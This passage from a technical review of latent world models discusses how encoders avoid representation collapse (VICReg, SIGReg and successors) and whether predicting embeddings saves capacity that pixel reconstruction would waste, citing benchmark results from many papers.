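In TD-MPC2, the reward and value losses also penalise a constant embedding. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal guarantee of this kind. If the errors in predicting rewards and next latent states are both zero everywhere, two states with different values never share an embedding, at least for policies whose value changes smoothly across the latent space.

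This was harder to achieve in training because DeepMDP had no target encoder, so the prediction loss pulled the embeddings towards zero while the reward loss pulled them apart. Gelada and colleagues found that this kept training stuck in poor solutions for much of its early phase. They added a reconstruction loss, which a constant embedding cannot satisfy because the decoder cannot reconstruct different frames from the same embedding.

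The reward loss also leaves room for the embeddings to shrink. If they all become ten times smaller, the reward head can multiply them by a number ten times larger and produce the same reward estimates. DeepMDP limits this shrinkage by restricting how steeply the estimates can change with the latent state.

With sparse rewards, nothing may keep the embeddings distinct. Until the robot first gets the block to its spot, every reward is 0, and so is the correct value for its behaviour so far. A model with a constant encoder can then predict the rewards, the values and the next latent state without error. Suppose the robot later succeeds in one frame out of a thousand and gets a reward of 1. If the model always predicts 0.001, its average squared error is only about 0.001, so the reward loss does little to counter a prediction loss that favours smaller embeddings. The value loss helps more at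 this stage, because the frames leading up to a success now have higher values than the rest.

TD-MPC2's stop-gradient can still help prevent collapse during long stretches without reward. LeWorldModel, which never uses rewards, relies on a penalty that spreads the embeddings out.

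## Can collapse be prevented by a penalty on the embeddings?

An alternative to blocking a gradient is to add a loss term that is large when different frames get similar embeddings. Detecting collapse requires comparing the embeddings of several frames, so the program computes this term on a batch, the group of frames it processes together in one update.

Contrastive losses compare the frames in a batch with each other. For each prediction $\hat z_i$, the model has to pick out the correct next embedding $z_i$ from all $N$ in the batch:

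$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(\hat z_i,\, z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\hat z_i,\, z_k)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right candidate, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that probability depends on small differences in similarity. A constant encoder makes all $N$ candidates equally similar, so the fraction is $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$, the same as for guessing (about 5.5 for 256 frames). Bardes, Ponce and LeCun object in *VICReg* (2021) that such losses need many frames for comparison, and therefore large batches or a store of old embeddings.

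### VICReg

Their own method uses statistics of the batch instead. For a batch of embeddings with $d$ numbers each, it computes

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + 0.0001}\Big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The variance term $v$ penalises each number in the embedding whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. The covariance term $c$ penalises numbers that vary together ($C$ is the covariance matrix). The third term is the squared distance between the embeddings of two altered copies of a picture. A world model uses the prediction error instead. The weights are 25 for the distance, 25 for $v$ and 1 for $c$.

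Take four frames of the robot's table and embeddings of two numbers:

| Block, vase | Constant encoder | Both numbers give the block | One number for each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, upright | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| left, fallen | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| right, upright | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| right, fallen | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Standard deviation of each number | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
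| Covariance | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| $v$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Penalty, $25v + c$ | 24.75 | 1.78 | 0 |

The constant encoder makes no prediction error, but it now has a penalty of 24.75. The last encoder has no penalty. Its penalty would also be zero if the second number recorded whether the leaves were moving instead of information about the vase, as long as the leaves' movement was unrelated to the block's position.

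The square root in $v$ helps prevent collapse. In the one-number example above, the embedding has a standard deviation of $ws$. Unpredictable noise pulls $w$ towards zero with a slope of $2w\sigma^2$, which fades as $w$ shrinks. The term $v$ pushes $w$ up with a nearly constant slope of $s$, so it is stronger when $w$ is small. If $v$ used the variance $w^2s^2$, its push would fade too, and Bardes and colleagues warn that the embeddings then collapse.

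With neither a stop-gradient nor a predictor, VICReg reached 73.2% on the ImageNet test, compared with 74.3% for BYOL and 71.3% for SimSiam.

### SIGReg, step by step

VICReg's two penalties can miss some kinds of redundancy. Suppose the first number in an embedding follows a bell curve, and the second equals either the first or its negative, with equal probability. Plotted against each other, the two form an X. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and they are uncorrelated, so $v$ and $c$ are both zero, even though the second number adds only a sign to the first.

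If we project the X onto one of its diagonals, half of the points land exactly on zero, which would not happen with a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, built a penalty on this idea. It pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. They call it SIGReg, and it works as follows:

1. The program draws random directions, each a vector $a$ of length one. LeWorldModel uses 1,024 of them.
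2. For each direction, it computes the dot product of $a$ with every embedding. This turns the batch into $N$ single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$.
3. It measures how far these numbers are from a standard bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley test:
$$T = N\int \Big|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{itx_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\,\Big|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$
4. The penalty is the average of $T$ over all directions.
5. The next update uses new directions.

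The sum inside the bars is the characteristic function of the batch. It gives the averages of $\cos(tx)$ and $\sin(tx)$ at each frequency $t$, and for a standard Gaussian it equals $e^{-t^2/2}$. $T$ averages about 1.06 for 128 embeddings drawn from a standard Gaussian, but it is at least 52 in every direction when all 128 are identical.

One-dimensional tests are enough because of the Cramér–Wold theorem. The characteristic function of the whole distribution at a vector $u$ is the average of $e^{iu\cdot z}$. If we write $u$ as a length $t$ times a direction $a$, this becomes the average of $e^{it(a\cdot z)}$, which is the characteristic function of the projection onto $a$, evaluated at $t$. So if all projections match the corresponding projections of a Gaussian, the whole characteristic function matches too, and the distribution must be that Gaussian because a characteristic function determines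 its distribution.

No program can test every direction, but Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16, redrawn at each update, easily did better than thousands of fixed ones. They also showed that if step 3 compared only the mean and standard deviation, the method would become VICReg as the number of directions grows.

### The argument for a Gaussian

Many spread-out distributions would rule out collapse. The reason to choose this one is that people may later freeze the encoder and train a probe for a task nobody anticipated during training. Suppose the probe is linear, with a small penalty of 0.1 on its weights. Along a direction in which the embeddings have variance $k$, the probe underestimates the correct weight by a fraction $0.1/(k+0.1)$. If two directions each have variance 1, it underestimates the weight by 9% whatever the task. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it underestimates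 by 5% along the first direction and 50% along the second. Equal variances are therefore safest for an unknown task, though unequal ones are better if the task happens to depend on the higher-variance direction.

This supports equal spread, but it doesn't show that the embeddings should have a bell shape. To argue for that shape, Balestriero and LeCun analysed probes that average the labels of nearby embeddings. They proved that, for a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the main part of the squared bias. The proof assumes that the density of the embeddings and the quantity being estimated are both smooth, and that later inputs come from the same distribution as the probe's training data. For nearest-neighbour probes, it also assumes that the quantity varies equally strongly, on average, in every direction of the embedding space. That is unlikely to hold for a robot's tasks,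 which depend far more on the block than on the tablecloth.

The theorem also leaves open what information the encoder should keep. Some proofs show that this kind of training recovers the true variables of a simple world, but according to *Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026), they rely on conditions such as Gaussian states and a particular kind of random transition. A later section discusses these proofs.

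### Is training more stable?

LeWorldModel adds SIGReg to its prediction loss with a weight of 0.1 and uses no stop-gradient. Maes and colleagues count this weight as the only effective hyperparameter, because the number of directions SIGReg uses made little difference. Trying every combination of ten values for each of PLDM's six weights would take a million training runs, compared with ten for LeWorldModel's single weight. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's success rate stayed above 80% for weights from 0.01 to 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5.

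During training, LeWorldModel's prediction loss fell steadily and its SIGReg penalty dropped quickly and then levelled off, whereas several of PLDM's seven loss terms went up and down. Over three training runs, the success rate on Push-T varied by about 2.8 points for LeWorldModel and 5 for PLDM.

However, the count of one hyperparameter covers only the loss. LeWorldModel also randomly switches off a tenth of the units in its predictor during training. Its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 78%, the same as PLDM's, without this step, and to 81% with a smaller predictor.

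The training loss also indicates a model's quality better than it does with a stop-gradient. Balestriero and LeCun found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between LeJEPA's loss and later accuracy in image recognition, so a researcher can compare models without labelled data.

### Where the Gaussian target causes trouble

Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg causes LeWorldModel's weak result in Two-Room, and geometry shows why it might. In a 192-dimensional Gaussian, nearly every embedding has a length close to $\sqrt{192}$, or 13.9, and two independent embeddings are almost at right angles, about 19.6 apart. To match this distribution, the encoder has to fold a two-dimensional sheet of positions through 192 dimensions, so even fairly close positions can end up far apart. A probe may still read the position, but the distance between the current and goal embeddings becomes a worse measure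 of how far the dot has to travel.

*Sub-JEPA* (2026) therefore applies the Gaussian penalty in several low-dimensional subspaces, and reports clear gains over LeWorldModel in four environments. A later comparison in *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable. Sub-JEPA had a higher success rate than LeWorldModel in Two-Room (91% against 75%), but a much lower one on Push-T (64% against 85%).

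The target also affects which states a planner treats as close to the goal. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) analyses a linear world with little noise, where training with SIGReg makes the distance measure each quantity relative to its spread in the training data. If the block's position had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the vase's had one of 1 centimetre, moving the vase by 1 centimetre would add as much to the distance as leaving the block 10 centimetres from its spot, even though nobody chose that weighting.

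SIGReg also enforces its target only weakly in small batches. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each, confined them to fewer dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. At the usual 5% level, the test accepted all the batches that filled only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled only 32. Using more directions did not help, but the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches when they contained 1,024 embeddings.

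The reason is sampling noise. When embeddings with $d$ numbers fill only $r$ dimensions, the variance of their projections differs from one direction to another. Das and Chaudhari estimate this effect at $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, while sampling noise contributes about $2/N$ for $N$ samples. LeWorldModel has $d = 192$ and $N = 128$. If it lost half its dimensions, the effect would be 0.010, less than the 0.016 from sampling noise. SIGReg would still favour the full space on average, but only weakly. Encoders that Das and Chaudhari trained with LeJEPA used far fewer effective dimensions than they had.

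PolarReg, a proposed replacement for SIGReg, separately controls the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them. On a dataset with 100 image categories, accuracy rose from 78.9% with SIGReg to 81.0% with an early version of PolarReg. Also requiring lengths and directions to be independent, as in a true Gaussian, reduced accuracy to 80.0%, which was still higher than with SIGReg. These tests involved image recognition, not planning.

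Yu, Hu and Xu (2026), in *QQWorld*, looked at outliers. When one projected value $h$ lies far from all the others, the Epps–Pulley test pulls it back with a force of about $\sqrt{\pi}\,h\,e^{-h^2/4}$. This is 0.13 at $h = 4$ and 0.001 at $h = 6$, so an embedding that has drifted far away tends to stay there. QQWorld sorts the projected values instead and pulls each towards the value that a bell curve would have at that rank:

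$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QQ}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (x_{(n)} - q_n)^2, \qquad q_n = \Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{n-0.5}{N}\Big)$$

where $x_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th smallest value and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rank into a position on the bell curve. This force grows with the distance. In a true Gaussian, 10% of embeddings exceed a certain length. In LeWorldModel 31.5% did, and in QQWorld 12.3%. Yu and colleagues also report a higher average planning success over four environments.

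### Freezing the encoder

A world model that uses a frozen, pretrained encoder, as DINO-WM does, needs no penalty because its prediction targets are fixed. But the encoder's own training still had to prevent collapse (V-JEPA 2 used a moving average), and the world model can use only the information that the encoder retains.

DINO-WM's frozen encoder also cannot adapt to a new environment. In Two-Room, Maes and colleagues trained linear probes to read the dot's position from both models. The probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the true position for DINO-WM and 0.996 for LeWorldModel. A small neural network could read the position almost perfectly from both, so the frozen encoder had kept it, but in a form less accessible to a linear probe. DINO-WM still planned better than LeWorldModel in Two-Room.

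### Embeddings that vary for the wrong reason

VICReg and SIGReg measure how much the embeddings vary, regardless of what causes the variation. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes a case in which this fails. Suppose every recording has a different background of random noise that stays the same throughout. An encoder that copies the background and ignores everything else can bring all of VICReg's terms to zero. The embedding never changes during a recording, so a predictor that returns its input is always right. The embeddings still vary from one recording to another, and their components are uncorrelated, which satisfies the remaining terms.

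To test this, they generated a million short videos of a dot moving around a square, with the dot's displacement as the action. They trained joint-embedding models with VICReg and with a contrastive loss, then trained linear probes to read the dot's position from rollouts. The models worked well when the background noise changed at every frame. When the noise stayed fixed within each video, the models failed to encode the dot's position, even after separate tuning for each noise level. A model trained by reconstruction still encoded it with fixed noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

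A second experiment had three dots: one moved by the action, one moving at random, and one that stayed still but was in a different place in each video. The table gives the typical error of the probe, in a square with sides of length 1:

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Contrastive | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Predicting the action from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
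| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

VICReg located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained encoder did. This is partial collapse, in which the embeddings still vary but have lost information about what the actions change. On the robot's table, the same bias would drop the fluttering leaves, as intended, but it might also lose the block. It would keep a vase that stands still during each recording but is in a different place each time.

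Sobal and colleagues used only toy videos and suggested several fixes, such as feeding the model the differences between frames or requiring embeddings to change over time. Work on LeWorldModel in 2026 found similar failures in simulated robot tasks. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that changing the weight of SIGReg to a third or three times its usual value does not fix the collapse. *Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) removes the part of the embedding that persists over time and applies SIGReg to the rest. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) adds a contrastive loss in which the wrong candidates come from the same recording as the right one. All the candidates share a background, so the model cannot use it to tell them apart.

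### Predictions that ignore the action

A planner also needs predictions that differ from one action to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Two-Room. For each of 512 starting points, they changed only the last action and measured how far the predicted state moved from the prediction for no movement. In LeWorldModel, the average shifts for different actions were small and overlapped heavily, so a planner would have little basis for choosing between those actions.

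Their model, Delta-JEPA, replaces SIGReg with a small network $D$ that has to work out the action from the change in the embedding:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Delta-JEPA}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + 10\,\lVert D(z_{t+1} - z_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The full version infers five actions from the change over five steps. With a constant encoder, the difference is always zero, so $D$ can only predict the average action. Any part of the embedding that encodes only a fixed background also cancels out. In the test with 512 starting points, Delta-JEPA's average shifts were clearly separate for different actions, and larger actions generally produced larger shifts.

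Zhang and colleagues compared planning success on 500 test recordings per task, averaged over three random seeds. One variant gave $D$ the two embeddings side by side instead of their difference:

| | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 93.7% | 64.3% | 76.1% | 57.3% |
| LeWorldModel | 74.9% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 64.1% |
| Delta-JEPA, embeddings side by side | 95.9% | 80.3% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
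| Delta-JEPA | 100% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% |

On Cube, almost all of the gain over LeWorldModel comes from adding action prediction. Predicting the action from the difference between the two embeddings, instead of from both side by side, matters most on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the embeddings are side by side, the encoder can put cues about the action into the second one without representing the movement itself.

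Two other papers replace SIGReg with a loss based on actions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) finds that predicting the action prevents collapse by itself. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) makes the task contrastive, so a constant encoder cannot beat chance. But preventing collapse may not be enough for good planning. In LeWAM, which also learns from actions, Fu and colleagues found that planning raised success on Push-T by 14.7 percentage points with SIGReg and by only 2.7 without it.

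Predicting actions can also make the encoder lose information about the scene, as it lost the still dot in the three-dot experiment. On Push-T, the squared error of a linear probe for the block's position was 0.189 with Delta-JEPA and 0.041 with LeWorldModel, although Delta-JEPA was far better on Cube. A network can often infer the action from the arm's movement alone, so this loss does not train the encoder to keep information about a vase that the arm never touches.

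## Does predicting embeddings save capacity that pixels would waste?

A reconstruction loss would prevent several of these failures. The usual reason for leaving it out concerns capacity, the limited amount of information that a latent state and a network's weights can hold. LeCun has made the argument since his 2022 position paper. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the detail in a video is either impossible to predict or irrelevant to the task.
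2. A reconstruction loss counts errors in all of that detail, so a model of limited size spends capacity on it.
3. A learned embedding can leave the detail out.
4. A model that predicts embeddings therefore has more capacity for what matters.

A small example shows that pixel losses can waste capacity in this way. It also shows that predicting embeddings saves this capacity only under a further assumption about what the embedding will leave out.

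### A ball against a background

Suppose a grey frame has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all. A ball covers 9 of them and differs from its surroundings by 1 unit of brightness. Faint stripes cover the whole frame, make each pixel 0.1 brighter or darker, and drift sideways at a steady speed. A decoded picture without the ball has a squared error of $9 \times 1^2 = 9$, while one without the stripes has an error of $4096 \times 0.1^2 \approx 41$. A model trained to minimize this error, with room for only one of them, will keep the stripes, even if the task depends on the ball. It would keep the ball only if the stripes changed each pixel by less than about 0.047.

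Now replace the stripes with flicker, in which every pixel independently becomes 0.1 brighter or darker at random. Leaving out the flicker also costs 41, but storing it would take 4,096 numbers instead of one:

| | Pixel error if left out | Numbers needed to store it | Pixel error saved per number | Self-prediction error per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Drifting stripes | 41 | 1 | 41 | 0 |
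| Flicker | 41 | 4,096 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last column assumes a penalty such as SIGReg, which keeps the variance of each number in the embedding near 1. The best guess for a number that changes completely at random is its mean, which gives an average squared error of 1. If each coordinate of the ball has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, the error is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The stripes drift steadily, so the model can predict them exactly.

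Self-prediction therefore encourages the encoder to drop the flicker but not the stripes, and both losses favour the stripes over the ball. Flicker is also a smaller problem for reconstruction than the argument implies. It adds a large error to the loss, but a small model gains almost nothing by storing it. The argument works best for something like a branch swaying in gusts. A few numbers can describe the sway and account for many pixels, so a reconstruction loss favours storing them, while a self-prediction loss favours dropping any unpredictable part of the sway.

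*H-JEPA* (2026), which presents a hierarchical world model, acknowledges the same limit in its analysis, which does not separate a predictably moving distraction, such as a clock or a fan, from the background.

### Unpredictable things that matter

Whether a model should drop something unpredictable depends on the task. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built small images of 12 by 12 pixels with a patch of 9 pixels in one corner. The patch switched on or off at random and determined which action would earn a reward. The rest of the image changed in a fully predictable way. After training, a linear probe tried to read the patch from the latent state, where guessing is right half the time:

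| Training signal | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction | 51% |
| Self-prediction, with the action as input | 52% |
| Self-prediction and reward | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 100% |

More capacity did not solve the problem. When Pendharkar enlarged the self-predictive model's latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024, accuracy rose only from 51% to 56%. Providing rewards on 2% of the steps helped much more, bringing accuracy to 77%. Reconstruction kept the patch along with every irrelevant feature. There was little need to discard information, since the standard latent state had 128 numbers for a 144-pixel image.

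An unpredictable feature can survive self-prediction if it helps to predict something else. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give the example of a traffic light. Nobody can predict its next colour, but its present colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. They proved that, when the anti-collapse penalty fixes how much information the embedding holds, an ideally trained model keeps a set of features $S$ that maximises

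$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the present values of those features and $I$ measures how much they reveal about the next values. In simple image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that a random feature became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting others. Pendharkar's patch predicted nothing else in the image, so this could not help it. The formula contains no reward, so it also gives no preference to a ball over stripes that are equally predictable.

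### Three theoretical results

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) studies why a model can reconstruct images well but learn poor features for recognising objects. A linear encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input keep the directions in which pixels vary most, as in principal component analysis. To test whether these directions are useful, Balestriero and LeCun filtered photographs from the TinyImageNet dataset and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the bottom directions, which account for 20%.

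Deeper networks also learned the top directions first and the more useful ones much later. This supports the claim about waste only under certain conditions. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification needed much the same features, even when the latent state was only a fifth the size of the image. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution made the mismatch worse. Balestriero and LeCun point out that an embedding with enough capacity can hold what both tasks need. They also found that hiding parts of the input during training can reduce the mismatch, depending on the images and the size of the hidden patches.

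Their experiments concern classification, in which the background is mostly a nuisance. A robot may need to know about a vase in the background.

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) analysed deep linear networks in a setting where JEPAs and reconstruction learn similar representations, and found that JEPAs are biased towards features with high regression coefficients. A regression coefficient measures how much the target changes per unit change in the input, like $a$ in the one-number example above. Suppose the leaves' brightness has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 30 with its next value, while the block's position has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The leaves have the larger covariance, but their coefficient is only 30/100 = 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the block. This bias would favour the block here, but it would also favour steadily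 drifting stripes.

The most direct comparison comes from Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. They solved both training problems exactly for linear models that learn from randomly altered copies of the data. The reconstruction model has to restore the original from an altered copy, while the joint-embedding model has to give two altered copies similar embeddings. Take data with one useful component and one irrelevant component, and an encoder with room for only one of them. Let the useful component have variance 1, and let the alterations add noise of variance 1 to it. The irrelevant component has variance $g$, and the alterations add fresh noise of variance $\alpha^2 g$ to it. With unlimited data, their formulas then say that the encoder keeps the useful component if

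$$\alpha^2 > 2g - 1 \ \text{ (reconstruction)}, \qquad \alpha^2 > 1 \ \text{ (joint embedding)}$$

When the irrelevant component is weak ($g = 0.25$), reconstruction needs no added noise on it, while joint embedding needs more noise than the data already contain. When it is strong ($g = 4$), reconstruction needs over seven times as much noise as the data contain, while joint embedding needs the same amount as before. The joint-embedding model compares only the share of each component that stays the same between the two copies, so the size of the irrelevant component cancels out.

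Neither method can make up for badly chosen alterations with more data, whereas a model trained on labels can. In a world model, the next frame plays much the same role as the second copy. Self-prediction can remove flicker without any added noise, because flicker differs between the two frames, but it cannot remove a fixed background, which is identical in both.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on photographs with increasing blur, noise or pixelation. Between the mildest and most severe levels, accuracy fell by an average of 25% for MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, compared with 12% for BYOL and 11% for DINO, which are joint-embedding methods. The linear results are a cleaner comparison because these three methods differ in more than the space in which they predict.

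These results leave out reward. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) included it in their analysis of linear models with distractions. Self-prediction helped when combined with learning from rewards, but when each method was used alone, reconstruction could give more useful features.

### The same agent with and without a decoder

Dreamer is a good test case because researchers can replace its reconstruction loss and keep almost everything else, including the reward head. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removes the decoder and compares each latent state with the encoder's embedding of the same frame. Its loss pushes the correlation between matching entries of the two vectors, measured across a batch, towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0. The agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and 50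 Meta-World tasks. A run of a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for Dreamer in the same code.

Removing the decoder mainly saved time on these standard tasks. If the decoder had been wasting a lot of capacity, removing it should also have raised scores. But Morihira and colleagues also tested five tasks in which they shrank the objects that matter. They reduced a target to a third of its size, a ball to a twelfth, or the width of a pole to a twentieth, so that some objects covered only a few pixels. R2-Dreamer clearly outscored the other methods on these tasks, including DreamerV3. As in the ball example, the objects that mattered were small, and this result is the best evidence that a pixel loss can neglect such objects.

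But R2-Dreamer also beat decoder-free agents that train on randomly shifted images, and its own score dropped when Morihira and colleagues added such shifts. So a model can lose information about a tiny object for reasons unrelated to a decoder.

In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used the R2-Dreamer code to build an agent that predicts the next frame's embedding from its history. They gave all the world models 12 million weights and the same amount of practice. Their agent did much better than DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four tasks that require navigating rooms from memory, and about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks.

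The gain came from learning to predict over time, not from dropping the decoder, since R2-Dreamer has no decoder either. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared when Bredis and colleagues used the current frame's embedding as the target instead of the next frame's. It also disappeared when they removed the transformer that processes the history. A model with a decoder could in principle learn to predict over time too.

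The replacement for the decoder also has to provide a strong enough training signal. *Dreamer-CDP* tests this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Dreamer's published score was 14.5%, and the version that predicts embeddings scored 16.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without either pixel reconstruction or embedding prediction, the score was 3.2%. MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values instead of pixels, scored 7.3%.

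Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025), adding a reconstruction loss to a planner lowered its performance on both easy and hard control tasks. The decoder was a plain network without image layers, so the input was probably a list of measurements, and wasted pixels probably don't explain the drop. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy trained on rollouts improved more when the world model had learned with a decoder. The paper notes that LeWorldModel planned better without one, and suggests that planning may benefit from a compact state, while learning a policy may need more detail about the objects.

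### Distracting backgrounds

Leaving pixels out should help most when the background moves. According to *Dreamer-CDP*, MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on ordinary Atari and control tasks, and better when training used natural backgrounds. But MuDreamer also predicts actions and values, both of which help separate the agent from the scenery. R2-Dreamer has not been tested this way. Morihira and colleagues name the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark with moving, irrelevant backgrounds, as future work.

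The moving-dot experiment described earlier shows a smaller advantage for joint-embedding models. Reconstruction also located the dot when the background noise changed in every frame, but it needed more tuning. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* reports that joint-embedding models needed no new settings as the noise grew stronger, while reconstruction did much worse unless its settings were adjusted.

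Static backgrounds are harder for latent prediction because it favors features that change slowly. *MotionJEPA* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of LeWorldModel's four test environments with a picture of wood grain, which a robot arm could easily encounter on a table. LeWorldModel's planning success fell substantially, most on Push-T and Reacher.

### The case for predicting pixels

In some tasks the best action depends on a few pixels. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues argued this in a 2024 paper subtitled "Visual Details Matter in Atari". Their world model, DIAMOND, generates the next frame in pixel space by diffusion. It doesn't compress the frame into a small latent state, so it doesn't have to choose between the ball and the stripes, but each prediction takes more computation. An agent trained entirely on its generated frames reached a mean of 1.46 times the human level on Atari 100k.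 EfficientZero, which has no decoder, reached a mean of 1.94, so a latent state can also keep enough detail for many of these games.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, combines reconstruction with prediction in a compressed space. It first trains an encoder and decoder to reproduce video, then freezes them and trains a larger model to predict the compressed frames. An agent trained inside this model learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. Reconstruction evidently did not prevent a large model from learning a long, difficult task, but Dreamer 4 differs from earlier versions in too many ways to show whether it helped.

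Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested whether one latent state can be both easy to predict and detailed enough to decode. They began with artificial observations of 102 numbers: two that changed with the agent's actions and 100 that were noise. All had similar variance, so reconstructing a noise number reduced the reconstruction loss about as much as reconstructing a useful one. With a latent state of 100 numbers, reconstruction alone kept the noise, and the next latent state was as hard to predict as the raw observation. A contrastive prediction loss alone kept little besides the two useful numbers. With both losses, the model reconstructed the observations nearly as well as with reconstruction alone, and its error in predicting the next latent state was almost 50 times lower.

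Scardecchia and Yang tested the combination on real videos of robot arms. They trained several encoders until they all reconstructed frames equally well, then trained the same video generator on each. The encoder that had also learned to predict the next latent state gave better videos, but it had needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction quality. Adding a loss for predicting future pixels made little difference.

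They reduced this cost by also giving the decoder an earlier frame. The decoder can copy the table and other unchanging details from that frame, so the latent state only has to describe what has changed. With equal training for all versions, they obtained these results:

| | Reconstruction alone | With an earlier frame | With an earlier frame and latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, familiar robot set-ups (thousandths) | 14.3 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
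| Pixel error, new robot set-ups | 36.2 | 31.5 | 27.5 |
| Pixel error, end of long rollouts | 47.9 | 44.6 | 39.1 |
| Error in predicting the next latent state | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.046 |
| Correlation with real robots' success, 10 generation steps | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| The same, 2 generation steps | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

For the last two rows, Scardecchia and Yang let three robot policies act inside the generated videos and had a vision-language model judge whether the policies succeeded. These rows come from a single training run, and the improvement from 0.51 to 0.62 is about the size of the statistical error. The gain with only two generation steps is much larger. This kind of evaluation requires a decoder because the judge needs pictures.

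### How much of the argument holds

A pixel loss can lead a model to encode the background and omit a small object when the latent state has little room and a few numbers can describe how the background varies. Tests with shrunken objects support this. Larger models and longer training reduce the problem, and removing the decoder changed scores little on standard tasks. Skipping pixel prediction still saves computation. R2-Dreamer has shorter training runs, and V-JEPA 2-AC plans faster, though its speedup is less clear evidence of the saving.

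The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a self-predictive model will use the capacity it saves on what matters. Its loss favours whatever helps predict the next latent state, whether that is the block, a ceiling fan or the grain of the table. If the designer wants the model to represent the block, the training signal has to depend on the block, for example through rewards or actions. Keeping a reconstruction term in the loss encourages the encoder to retain objects that nobody thought to reward, although the smallest objects still contribute little to that term.

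## What information do the learned states keep and drop?

The self-prediction loss alone does not push an encoder to keep any information, because a constant embedding already brings the loss to zero. For example, a traffic light helps to predict what a cyclist will do, but encoding the light can help in this way only if something else keeps the cyclist in the embedding.

The information that learned states keep can depend on the method that prevents collapse, a reward or value loss, or an extra prediction target such as the action or the pixels. The anti-collapse method gives the least specific control over which information is kept. According to *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), a "lazy" encoder can satisfy the SIGReg anti-collapse penalty while capturing only the minimum physical information needed to lower the prediction loss.

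### Three levels of sufficiency

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) classifies encoders by what their latent states are sufficient to predict. The encoders may use the whole history of observations and actions.

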